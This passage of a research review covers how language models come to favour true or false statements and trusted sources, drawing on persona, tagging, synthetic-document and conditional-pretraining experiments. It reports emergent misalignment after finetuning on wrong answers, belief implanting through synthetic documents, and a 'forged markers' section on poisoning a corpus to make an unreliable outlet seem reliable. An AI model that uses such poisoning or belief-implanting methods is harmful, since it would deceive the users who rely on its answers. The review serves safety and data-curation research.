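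A second experiment is more convincing. Agents A, B and C used all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only three. The researchers tested the model's predictions for those four agents on the remaining operator. D had been unreliable on all three of its operators, G had been reliable on all three, and E and F were mixed. The two versions of the corpus differed only in A, B and C. In one, A and B were reliable on every operator and C was unreliable on every operator. In the other, each was reliable on two operators, with little overlap.

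With the persona in place, the model generally predicted the true answer from G and the false one from D. Without it, there was no clear pattern, and the model predicted the *false* answer from G, the most reliable of the new agents. Joshi and colleagues explain that the training agent whose record most resembled G's was unreliable on the missing operator. The model seems to have predicted each agent's answers from those of a similar agent, which works only if agents that are reliable on some topics are also reliable on others. Developers who hope a model will learn which sources are reliable therefore depend on those sources being reliable across a fairly wide range of topics.

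The model's activations also encoded the answer it was not about to give. For the missing operator, the researchers fitted one probe to recover the true answer and another to recover the false one, using activations from before the digit where the two answers differ. For D, the unreliable agent, the probes recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96% of the time. For G, the figures were 100% and 79%. Control probes, which looked for the answer to an unrelated operation, reached at most 48%. The network therefore appears to compute both answers and then choose between them according to who is speaking. This would help honesty training, which would have to change only the choice.

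But nothing in the arithmetic makes one meaning truer than the other. If the researchers had swapped the words "true" and "false" in their notes, the training text would have been the same, and the model would still have learned that speakers fall into two camps, each with its own rules. Only the labels distinguish the true side from the false one here, whereas in the previous section's corpus there is one right answer and the errors are random. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can conclude the model has robustly learned truthfulness without knowing which features it uses to cluster agents.

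### The TruthfulQA result

The best-known result from this work comes from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. Joshi and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether blood type affects personality. They finetuned it on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the remaining 164. An automated judge rated 74% of its answers truthful, up from 39% before finetuning. Finetuning on false answers instead lowered the share to 10%. The test questions shared no facts with the training questions, so the researchers concluded that finetuning had selected a truthful or untruthful persona that was already in the model. Training on a fifth of the questions was enough to get the full improvement.

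The result is now mostly of historical interest, partly because of its confounds. As the researchers point out, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false presupposition, and "no" is often the right answer. A model could therefore improve by learning to contradict the question. Finetuning on two ordinary question-answering datasets gave 24% and 38%, which rules out practice at answering questions as the explanation. But those datasets don't teach a model to contradict the question, so they don't test for this. The improvement also largely failed to carry over to 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, where truthful finetuning moved the score from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of more than 10 points on each figure. Untruthful finetuning carried over much better and lowered the score to 31%.

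In recent models, damage of this kind can spread well beyond factual questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on harmless-looking wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted by how wrong they were. When they then asked unrelated open-ended questions, the share of misaligned replies rose from 4% after training on the mildest mathematical errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The finetuned models gave wrong answers when asked, but still assigned more probability to the right answer in multiple-choice questions.

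The persona idea is one possible explanation. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They suggest predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Someone who confidently explains that 7 × 8 is 12 is perhaps joking or malicious, and training on the example makes the assistant a little more like that person.

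They apply the same reasoning to models that become broadly hostile after training on insecure code. The effect disappears when the prompts in the training data ask for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions. False text might likewise do less harm in pretraining if its context makes clear why it is false. However, that experiment involved finetuning on conversations, and pretraining documents rarely explain why the text they contain is false.

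### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

Joshi and colleagues made the true and false meanings equally complicated, and left open whether truth is easier to model than falsehood in real text. If it is, a model could favour true statements without relying on speakers or grouping. Konstantin Krestnikov set out to test this possibility in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, which first appeared in March 2026 and changed substantially in later versions.

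Krestnikov's main corpus contains 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. Nothing before a solution indicates whether it is correct. For example, the correct solution for simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15. In the random-error corpus, the incorrect solution contains an arbitrary mistake and might end with 2x + 11. In the coherent corpus, the incorrect solutions to all problems of a given type use the same mistaken rule. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the bracket becomes 6x + 5 and the solution ends with 2x + 5.

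When the errors in the training data are random, comparing the probabilities a model gives to a correct and an incorrect solution is a badly biased test of whether it prefers the truth. Consider a model that has no such preference and only reproduces the frequencies in its training data, where half the solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 1/2. If the error can take ten equally likely forms, each gets 1/20. The correct solution is then always more probable than the incorrect one it is compared with, and holds 0.5/0.55 = 91% of their combined probability, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

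The current version of the study instead compares the correct solution with all the wrong ones:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c) + \sum_{w \in W} p(w)},$$

where $c$ is the correct solution and $W$ contains every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced for that problem. The frequency-matching model now scores 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 50%, and it would do so for any number of possible errors. A share clearly above 50% means that the model favours the correct solution by more than its frequency would justify. A share below 50% is harder to interpret, because a model that can't do the mathematics also scores low.

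When errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a share of 59.0%, which is 9 points above 50%. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one was biased and overstated this preference. The correct solution's share was then 77.6%, and it won 87.4% of the comparisons, which suggested excesses of 28 and 37 points. The unbiased share was almost the same, 59.4%, on a second corpus in which each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. Smaller models showed no preference on the main corpus, although the correct solution won between 72% and 89% of their pairwise comparisons.

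Against a single coherent rule, the preference disappeared. The correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter, which makes them more probable. What decided the matter was frequency. When 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model considered the false solution more probable in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, in 90%. (Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong solution.)

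Random errors had a very different effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one a share of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency alone.

Krestnikov also tried ordinary text, replacing names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. When each name always had the same replacement, the model had no way to tell which version was real, and it picked the original paragraph 46% to 49% of the time, close to chance.

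### Errors that a model can learn to predict

Unlike random errors, a coherent rule is simple, applies everywhere, and produces only one wrong answer per problem. To find out which of these properties matters, Krestnikov designed errors that come from a fixed table but vary in how easily a model can predict them. Each false answer to a multiplication problem is the right answer plus one of ten offsets. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determines the offset. For example, 23 × 14 is 322, so if the 3 in 23 selects an offset of 7, the false answer in the corpus is always 329. In harder versions, the offset depends on the sum of two or three last digits. In another version, a formula using all the numbers chooses from a larger set of errors, and none of the models learned it.

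The table gives the correct answer's share for two of the model sizes, on problems that the models had not seen in training.

| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a formula that the model never learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From three last digits | 48.8% | not run |
| From two last digits | 49.2% | not run |
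| From one last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One rule for every problem | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

If a model can't learn the deterministic formula that produces a set of errors, it can't predict them any better than random errors, and the correct answer keeps its advantage. The correct answer loses that advantage once the model can partly predict the errors, so its advantage in these corpora depends on which model is being trained. A larger model might learn patterns in human error that a smaller one can't, although the results here barely change between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

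The 474-million-parameter model still favoured the correct answer over the error that the digit selected, giving it about 65% of the probability when those were the only two options, so the 43% does not indicate a preference for the false system. Together, the two figures imply that the model gave very roughly 43% to the correct answer, 24% to the selected error and 33% to other wrong answers. The model seems to have only partly learned the false system and to be uncertain of the answer. Krestnikov says the data cannot show whether the model shifted towards the false system or lost confidence in the correct answer.

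### What Krestnikov withdrew

The original version of the study made the bolder claim that a model prefers whichever body of statements it can compress into the shorter description, so its preference for truth grows with the complexity of the falsehoods. One test drew the false solutions from a varying number of rules, assigned to problems at random. Going from two false rules to ten raised the correct solution's win rate in pairwise comparisons from 79% to 90%, as the theory predicted. But its share of the probability when compared with all the possible wrong solutions at once fell from 48% to 39%, so the pairwise gain came from splitting the false probability among more wrong solutions. In another test, varying the number of constants that a false rule had to store made little difference in the largest model.

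Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that the preference grows with complexity, that coherent errors fall below chance, and that the effect appears at every scale. The paper's title still refers to compression, but Krestnikov now describes compression as a motivation that the experiments did not measure.

The remaining claim is narrower and has an exception for which Krestnikov has no explanation. In the test with stored constants, one simple false rule lost to the truth in every size of model, with the correct answer's share at 56% for 86 million parameters and 63% for 3.5 million. Most of the other evidence comes from formal mathematics. The study measures which answer a model would give, and nobody fitted probes to these models, so it provides no direct evidence about whether they represent truth internally.

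### Why shared errors are different

The contrast between random and shared error also appears in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, in which Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied when a model can become more accurate than any of the people it imitates. They finetuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on paragraphs about fictional people and places written by simulated experts. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random errors in place of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probability, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

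This is a majority vote. If 20% of the experts give the right answer and the other 80% are spread evenly over fifty wrong ones, each wrong answer gets under 2% and the right answer wins. If the 80% share one misconception, the misconception wins. As Abreu and colleagues note, real non-experts often share misconceptions, so developers can't rely on the vote.

They suggest that a model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of medical questions and 50% of legal ones, and a lawyer is the reverse. Each is right 70% of the time overall. If both write equally about both subjects, the combined text is also right 70% of the time. If the doctor writes 80% of the medical text and the lawyer 80% of the legal text, it is right 82% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). In general, for two experts $a$ and $b$, an improvement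 requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0,$$

where $r$ is how well each expert does on a question and $g$ is the share of the text on that question that the expert writes. In the doctor's and lawyer's case the product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both subjects.

This favours weighting pretraining sources by topic instead of giving each source a single reliability score. The experiment only partly supports this idea. Accuracy was high when the simulated experts kept closely to their own subjects, but their errors were still random substitutions, so the experiment did not include the shared misconceptions that motivated it.

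### Grouping a consistent false system

These results seem to conflict with the case for grouping falsehoods together. Ravfogel and colleagues' model learned to separate true from false when its corpus grouped them, while Krestnikov's models gave true and false answers about equal weight when the false ones followed a consistent rule. Some of the conflict arises because the experiments tested different things. Krestnikov's problems gave no hint about which kind of solution would follow, so a model could do no better than divide its weight between them. Joshi and colleagues' false meanings were just as consistent, but the speakers' names indicated which meanings to expect, and the model gave the answers that matched each group of speakers. A model can evidently keep a coherent false system separate from the truth when the text signals which one is being used.

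The entropy argument for grouping still applies to consistent errors, and with a single rival answer the saving is still $H(\rho)$ bits, but the model needs different knowledge to achieve it. With random errors, the model has to check statements against the facts. When errors form a system, it can learn the system and recognise it directly. A probe would probably still find a direction that separates true statements from the errors, and it might score very well. But the direction could represent which system a statement belongs to, in which case it would not help detect a falsehood that belongs to neither.

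So a curator grouping unreliable text should consider how its falsehoods relate to one another. Coordinated propaganda is the worst case because it repeats the same claims in many places. The model can learn those claims as facts, and grouping makes the pattern easier to learn. If the propaganda also outnumbers accurate text on its subject, Krestnikov's frequency results suggest that the model will default to the false version.

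Conspiracy websites share some claims but contradict one another about who did what and why, and those contradictions are harder for a model to predict. Each novel is internally consistent, but thousands of novels disagree with one another, so a large and varied collection of fiction might behave more like random error. However, a model can usually recognise fiction by its style and may never need to compare it with the facts.

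Consistent errors are therefore a second reason to mix topics within each group of false statements. A group could combine flat-earth claims, wrong capital cities, bad medical advice and invented sports results, which share little apart from being false. Nobody has tried such a mixture in a pretraining run.

False belief systems in the real world are vulnerable because they conflict with other facts, and the simplest of these experiments leave out such conflicts. Someone who denies the Moon landing, for example, has to explain the rocks that astronauts brought back. In one variant, Krestnikov added checks that tied the coherent false solutions to other parts of mathematics. The correct solution then won 71% of comparisons in the smallest models and 61% in the largest. Only the pairwise measure is available for this variant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result suggests that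 a curator should keep plenty of accurate text that touches on the same subjects as the false text.

### "False", or only "that speaker"?

Even if grouping works as intended, the model might learn that a certain kind of speaker says certain things without learning that those things are false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides the best evidence that a large model can represent what a speaker would say separately from whether it is true. They had Llama 3.3 70B role-play historical characters and collected statements that are now known to be false but that the character would have accepted, such as, for Charles Darwin, that an invisible aether carries light. They then scored the statements with truth probes, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

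Finetuning on 300 answers in character as Darwin was enough to make the model identify as him 98% of the time. Statements that Darwin would have accepted moved only 0.05 towards "true", and the model defended them only 14% of the time when the user objected that many experts disagree. Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a probe to distinguish falsehoods Darwin would accept from those he would reject, and its direction was almost at right angles to that of the truth probe. The model seems to have represented what Darwin would say separately from what is true.

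Heavier training made the distinction less clear. A fuller procedure trains the model on a written description of the character's worldview and then on self-descriptions in character. It moved the statements by 0.124 and raised the rate of defence to 62%. The largest shift occurred in models that the researchers had made broadly misaligned by finetuning them on a narrow set of harmful examples. False statements that excused or denied historical atrocities moved by 0.28, and the truth direction rotated to a cosine of about 0.58 with the original. These models were not playing a named character, so perhaps they had no character to attribute the false statements to. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly guess that character finetuning selects a character the model already contains, while misalignment training gives the model a different worldview.

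A coherent story can have a comparable effect on a single fact. For each of 12 facts from recent news, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made two training sets that asserted a false version of the fact. They generated one by telling a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false, and the other by giving a model a detailed world in which that version was true. They removed those instructions before training.

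After finetuning on the story-based data, most of the models represented the false version as truer than the real one. This data also produced less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers think this is because the model no longer had to assert something it represented as false. This outcome is more dangerous for truth representations, since the false fact replaces the true one and the model's behaviour gives less sign of it. A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of either kind of data.

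Both studies began with large models that had already learned the facts and could separate true from false. A model in pretraining has to form its truth representation while reading the false text, and it may have no earlier knowledge that contradicts a speaker's claims. Of the experiments in this section, only Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment compares internal representations in models trained from scratch on differently arranged text. It can't measure honesty because it has no assistant stage.

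That corpus could, however, answer the question about speakers. Its unreliable agents use the true meaning up to 20% of the time, and its reliable ones sometimes use the false meaning. Researchers could therefore fit a probe just after the answer and compare its scores for a true equation from C and a false one from A. If the probe scored C's equation as false because C is usually wrong, the model would have learned little more than who is speaking. In the arithmetic models, Joshi and colleagues placed their probes before the point where the true and false answers diverge, so their results don't show whether the models learned to represent an equation's truth or little more than its speaker.

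## Finetuning experiments on whether models learn which sources to trust

In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, an agent's name affected what the model predicted that agent would write. A developer who labels sources also wants the label to affect how much the model learns from a text, so that it later answers questions as if the reliable source's claims were true and gives less weight to the unreliable source's claims. Finetuning experiments can test this directly because the researcher decides what each source gets right.

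### Two tags and 4,000 famous people

The main evidence comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024). The paper finetunes Pythia-2.8B on short texts about 4,000 famous people and gives most of these people an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Some texts are statements that link an alias to a person, and each starts with a tag, which is also a random string. The rest are mostly questions and answers about an alias. Each statement and question is a separate document, so the two never appear side by side.

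For example, the reliable tag might be "qwerty" and the unreliable one "mvhtsk". In the first stage, the model reads "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and, in other documents, five questions about xyz with answers that fit Cleopatra, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". It also reads "mvhtsk abc Socrates", but the answers about abc fit someone else, such as a person who lived in the UK. There are 1,000 aliases of each kind. Remembering that xyz is Cleopatra helps the model predict the answers about xyz, but remembering that abc is Socrates makes its predictions about abc worse.

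The second stage uses new aliases and people but keeps the same tags. The model trains on "qwerty bgn Darwin" and "mvhtsk qwe Curie", with no questions about either alias, so nothing in this stage rewards it for treating the two statements differently. The researchers then ask what bgn and qwe did for a living. A model that had learned both statements would answer "scientist" each time.

Over 20 runs, each with fresh aliases, tags and groupings, the model answered more questions correctly when the reliable tag had introduced the alias. The difference was small but statistically clear. Training losses were nearly identical for both kinds of statement, so the model had learned them equally well as text, and the tags affected only how much a statement influenced answers to other questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the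 model learns, although nobody designed the training to do that.

Real sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the researchers also varied how well the tags predicted whether a statement agreed with the answers. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's occasional false statements more than the unreliable tag's occasional true ones, even though the answers it had read contradicted the false statements and supported the true ones. A model trained this way on news might learn a good newspaper's rare errors better than a bad website's correct reports.

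### What the effect depends on

The effect first became noticeable in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and grew with model size. The researchers expected this, because a model has to know that Socrates did not live in the UK before it can tell that a statement conflicts with an answer. The effect also appeared in Llama-2-7B. In T5-3B, which has a different architecture, it appeared on this dataset but not on a second one about books and films. A tiny model that the researchers trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weak version of the effect, so pretraining isn't necessary for it.

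Larger batches (more documents per weight update) weakened the effect, and it nearly disappeared when a single update covered almost the whole dataset. Accuracy also fell on every kind of question, so batch size may not be the specific cause. But pretraining batches contain millions of tokens, far more than the 256 short texts in the main experiment, and nobody has tested the effect at that scale.

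On direct questions about who an alias stands for, the effect appeared only when the statement put the person's name last, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". If the alias came after the name, the model could barely use the statement. This fits an earlier finding, the reversal curse, that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

One result is still unexplained. In the second stage, the researchers also introduced some aliases with a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions such as "What is the name of bgn?", the model did better with these aliases than with those under the reliable tag. When the researchers combined both stages into a single training run, the model did better with the aliases under the reliable tag.

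If the two-stage result is typical, the first stage mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, and a source with no record was at least as persuasive as one with a perfect record. Labelling only the reliable sources in a corpus might then achieve little, because the unreliable ones would need labels too. The model would also believe a hoax website with a new address by default.

### Why a tag would change learning

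Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, which could both be at work. The first is gradient alignment. When a model trains on a document, the gradient determines how each weight changes. A small training step on a statement also changes the loss on a related question, by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{question}} \approx -\eta \,\nabla L_{\text{statement}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{question}},$$

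where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose the model has only two weights, and the question's gradient is (1, 1). A statement with gradient (1, 2) lowers the question's loss by 3η, while one with gradient (2, −1) lowers it by only η. Both gradients have the same length, so both steps lower the statement's own loss equally, by 5η. A model can therefore memorise two statements equally well and still make much more use of one of them.

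The measurements partly support this idea. After the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new statements, the gradients of those with the reliable tag were already more closely aligned with the gradients of their questions. The reason is less clear, but ordinary training in small batches is known to favour weights for which different examples have similar gradients. This would also explain why large batches weakened the effect, although the general drop in accuracy leaves this uncertain.

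The second mechanism is selective retrieval. The model might store statements with different tags in slightly different ways, learn in the first stage to use only those with reliable tags when answering, and then treat new statements the same way. To test this, the researchers fitted linear probes to the model's activations as it answered questions about aliases from the first stage. In the standard format, the probes could not identify which tag had introduced an alias, or even whether a statement had introduced it, but they succeeded when the alias came before the tag. So in the standard format, the model probably doesn't look up a statement's source when it answers.

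This matters for whether source labels can strengthen a truth direction, because a source's reliability can affect what a model learns without leaving any linear trace of the source in its later activations. The researchers probed for the tag but not for truth. A truth probe on "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe is Curie" after the second stage would show whether the model represents the first as truer. The experiment also doesn't measure honesty, since the model was never trained as an assistant.

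### A larger model and two invented newspapers

The largest model in this line of work is GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. *Taken out of context* (2023) finetuned it on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots, each with one task, such as replying in German. Two invented sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of every chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included an unsourced description that matched one of the two. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

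The model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when TechNews had been right about all 40, 100% when it had been right about 90% of them, 92% when it had been right about 75%, and 60% when the two sources were equally reliable. However, this experiment tested recall. When the researchers asked the model to act as the chatbot that the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

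Both experiments use models that are now old. More recent work has studied related questions on newer models, but no known study repeats the two-stage design at the scale of a current leading model.

### Formal style as a sign of reliability

Newspaper articles and forum posts already differ in style, unlike random tags, which have no meaning until the experiment gives them one. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether pretrained models learn more from some styles than from others. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies for each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. Llama-2-7B was trained on five versions of one biography in one style and five versions of the other in a second style. The score is how often the model assigned higher probability to the facts presented in a given style, so 50%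 means no preference.

The model preferred facts from newspaper-style text to those from novel-style text 63.9% of the time, and to those from social media posts 60.7% of the time. It showed almost no preference between newspapers and scientific reports (50.3%). It preferred facts from well-spelled text to those from poorly spelled text 59.5% of the time. The preference for newspapers was about as strong when the test sentences read like a novel, so the model was not simply matching the style of the test. In the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size and reached 77.3% in Pythia-6.9B.

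Li and colleagues propose that models favour text with features that marked agreement with other text earlier in training. They tested this with two groups of invented newspapers, A and B, that gave conflicting biographies of the same people. For some people, the training data also included biographies in a neutral style, most of which agreed with group A. For the rest, it included only one version from each group. The model came to prefer group A's version for the people without neutral biographies, and this preference grew with the share of neutral biographies that agreed with A. The model showed no preference when the neutral biographies were evenly split. The result also held when the groups differed only in whether an issue number was above or below 1,000, so the cue need not be a fixed word.

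The preference for newspaper style was just as easy to change. It disappeared when the neutral biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and the model preferred novels when nine out of ten biographies supported the novels. These experiments show that agreement can create and reverse a preference in finetuning. It is reasonable to guess that agreement also created the original preference in pretraining, but Li and colleagues did not have the computing power to test this.

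### Credible names that made no difference

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) report the main contrary evidence. They implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on thousands of model-written documents that treat a claim as true. In separate tests, they replaced the fictional people and institutions in the documents with famous, credible ones, used different but believable fictional names, or removed every affiliation. None of these changes made any real difference to how strongly the model adopted the false fact.

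Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief in the invented story on some measures. This is weak evidence that models prefer formal text, because the rewriting also made the documents more generic, and the drop was largest on a test that itself used technical language. Agreement between the documents and the story had a clearer effect. When Slocum and colleagues revised poor documents to contradict the story less often, or to support it more directly, belief rose substantially. Making the documents look more realistic raised it much less.

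The researchers also tested an explicit warning, beginning each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The model could easily identify such documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still implanted all but the most absurd claims about as well as training without the notice. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that finetuning on documents that flag a claim as false can make a model believe it.

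One kind of warning did keep the model from adopting the false facts. Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations with a system prompt stating that the facts were false and instructing it to pretend they were true. They suggest that this training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers.

### What would reconcile the results

A meaningless string can affect learning while "this is false" barely does, probably because a label has to have predicted something in earlier training. In the first stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, using statements under one tag lowered the loss and using those under the other did not. A model has had no such training with a notice at the top of a synthetic document. The researchers also ran a version without the first stage, using "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model learned the "is" statements better when tested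 directly on who an alias was, but not when tested on things like where the person had lived. This suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words explains only part of the effect.

Famous institutions are a harder case because a pretrained model has already read a lot about them. Models seem to associate sources with credibility. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement with trusted publishers on disputed claims rose from near chance to as much as 80% as Google's PaLM-2 grew larger. But an institution's name in the body of an article is a poor guide to who wrote it. Because hoaxes also mention Harvard, a mention of Harvard may have predicted very little about an article's reliability in pretraining.

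Slocum and colleagues also trained their model on 40,000 synthetic documents that all supported the same claim, with no new documents opposing it, so the model did not have to choose between conflicting sources in that data. Even when Li and colleagues used equal numbers of two conflicting versions of a biography, the preferred style prevailed only about 60% of the time. Repetition on the scale of 40,000 documents could easily overwhelm such a modest effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found something similar for text in a prompt. The 13 open models it tested preferred government and newspaper sources, but repeating a claim from less credible sources was enough to reverse that preference.

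Researchers could separate these explanations by first giving invented institutions good and bad track records, then training a model on synthetic documents in which those institutions disagree. If the records affected which claims the model believed, credible names failed in the original test because they had no useful track record or because no source contradicted them. If the records had no effect, implicit meta-learning may be too weak to matter in realistic text.

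Telling a model how reliable a source is would not be a good substitute for a track record. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions along with a source's prediction and its stated accuracy. With four options, a prediction from a source that is right 25% of the time provides no information, and a prediction from a source that is never right must be wrong. Both models still moved substantially towards the predicted answer in both cases.

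This implies that the sources in a labelled corpus have to make claims that other documents also address. If a website covers a subject that no other document does, the model has nothing to compare the website's claims with. The corpus also has to include unreliable sources. If a developer removes them all, the labels no longer distinguish reliable text from unreliable text, much as the truth bit became useless in the four-token world when every sequence was true.

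The label should also come before the text. The model's activations grouped the invented newspapers by reliability when Li and colleagues put the newspaper's name at the start of each biography, but not when they put it at the end.

### Forged markers of reliability

In all these experiments, the model learns to trust a source when it agrees with the rest of the training data, whether or not that data is true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could therefore make an unreliable source look reliable. Someone could exploit this by publishing many neutral-looking pages that agree with one outlet, then using that outlet to make new claims. In Li and colleagues' experiment, pages like these were enough to make the model prefer novels to newspapers. Formal style is even easier to fake, since language models can write like a newspaper.

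In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to trust a tag, whatever it contained. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, each preceded by a "facts" tag that stated the fact. The documents always agreed with the tag. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The original model treated the fact as its own knowledge in 9% of its answers, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

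The tag also seems to have affected how the model internally represents falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the middle layers while the model answered. When the tag contained a false fact, the signal was clear in the original model but close to zero in the trained model. The trained model's signal was higher when the same false statement appeared in the prompt without the tag. This measure is cruder than a truth probe, but the result suggests that a label that always agrees with its text may teach a model to stop checking whether the text is true, which would weaken the representation the label was supposed to strengthen.

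The larger Qwen3.6-27B seems to have kept better track of where the information came from. After similar training, it acted on about 90% of the false facts, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model also gave up its new beliefs under pressure more easily than a model trained on documents about a single fact.

Recognisable brands create a similar vulnerability. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that read images as well as text treat some news outlets as more credible than others, and warns that people could exploit this to launder or suppress content. Developers have some protection in pretraining if they attach the source labels themselves, based on where they found each document, and remove any imitation labels from the text. They can also write the labels in special tokens that users cannot type. Neither measure helps when a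 source changes hands, because someone who buys a respected website's expired address also acquires its reputation.

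## Pretraining runs with source labels on every document

A model can learn to rely on a tag during finetuning, but by then it has already been trained on most of its text without source labels. Conditional pretraining labels each document from the start, for example with its web address, quality score or topic, so the model learns to predict the text given the label. Several groups have pretrained otherwise identical models with and without labels, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters.

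### What a label changes

In a labelled corpus, a document might look like this:

> URL: en.wikipedia.org
>
> Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969.

The label comes first, and developers usually compute the loss on the document alone:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $c$ is the label and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the document's tokens. The model can use the address to predict the text, but training does not push it to predict the address.

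Without a label, the model has to work out the source from the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write its prediction as a sum over the possible sources $s$:

$$P(w \mid h) = \sum_s P(w \mid s, h)\; P(s \mid h),$$

where $w$ is the next token and $h$ is the text so far.

Suppose a text begins "The Moon landing was" and could come from only two places. In an encyclopedia, the next word is "staged" one time in a thousand, and on a hoax website it is "staged" half the time. If the opening words suggest a 20% chance of the hoax website, the model should give "staged" a probability of 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.10. If a label identifies the source, the right probability is either 0.001 or 0.5, and the model no longer needs to estimate $P(s \mid h)$, the probability of each source given the preceding text. That makes prediction easier, but it also removes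 a reason to learn to recognise an unreliable text from its content.

### Control codes and preference tags

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on documents that each began with a code for the source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum. They also put each web page's URL before its text, so a user could make up a URL to choose the outlet, subject and date of the generated text.

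The researchers also used the model to rank sources by how likely they were to have produced a given statement. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three were Reddit's forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. When they removed the full stop, the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three. Keskar and colleagues warned that these rankings do not measure whether a statement is true, since competing claims often appear in the same source.

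In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tagged each sentence as good or bad instead of labelling its source. An automated scorer rated the sentences, and the tag was placed in front of each one. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, then generated text after the good tag. When the tags marked offensive language, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Using tags throughout pretraining also worked better than adding them only towards the end. Korbak and colleagues cite falsehoods as one reason for the work, but their experiments covered offensive language, personal information and code formatting, which a program can score without checking facts.

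### Web addresses and a cooldown

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labels in more realistic pretraining. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name (such as "en.wikipedia.org") before its text. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, they trained the model on text without labels. This improved average scores for models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

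The main comparison used 1.6-billion-parameter models and ten standard tests of knowledge and common sense. After 160 billion tokens, the labelled model averaged 56.7 and the ordinary one 55.7. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. Scores rise slowly at this stage of training, which is why a one-point gain corresponds to such a large reduction in data. On TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, the labelled model scored 38.5 and the ordinary one 35.2. The ordinary model scored 37.8 with more data, so extra text produced most of the same gain.

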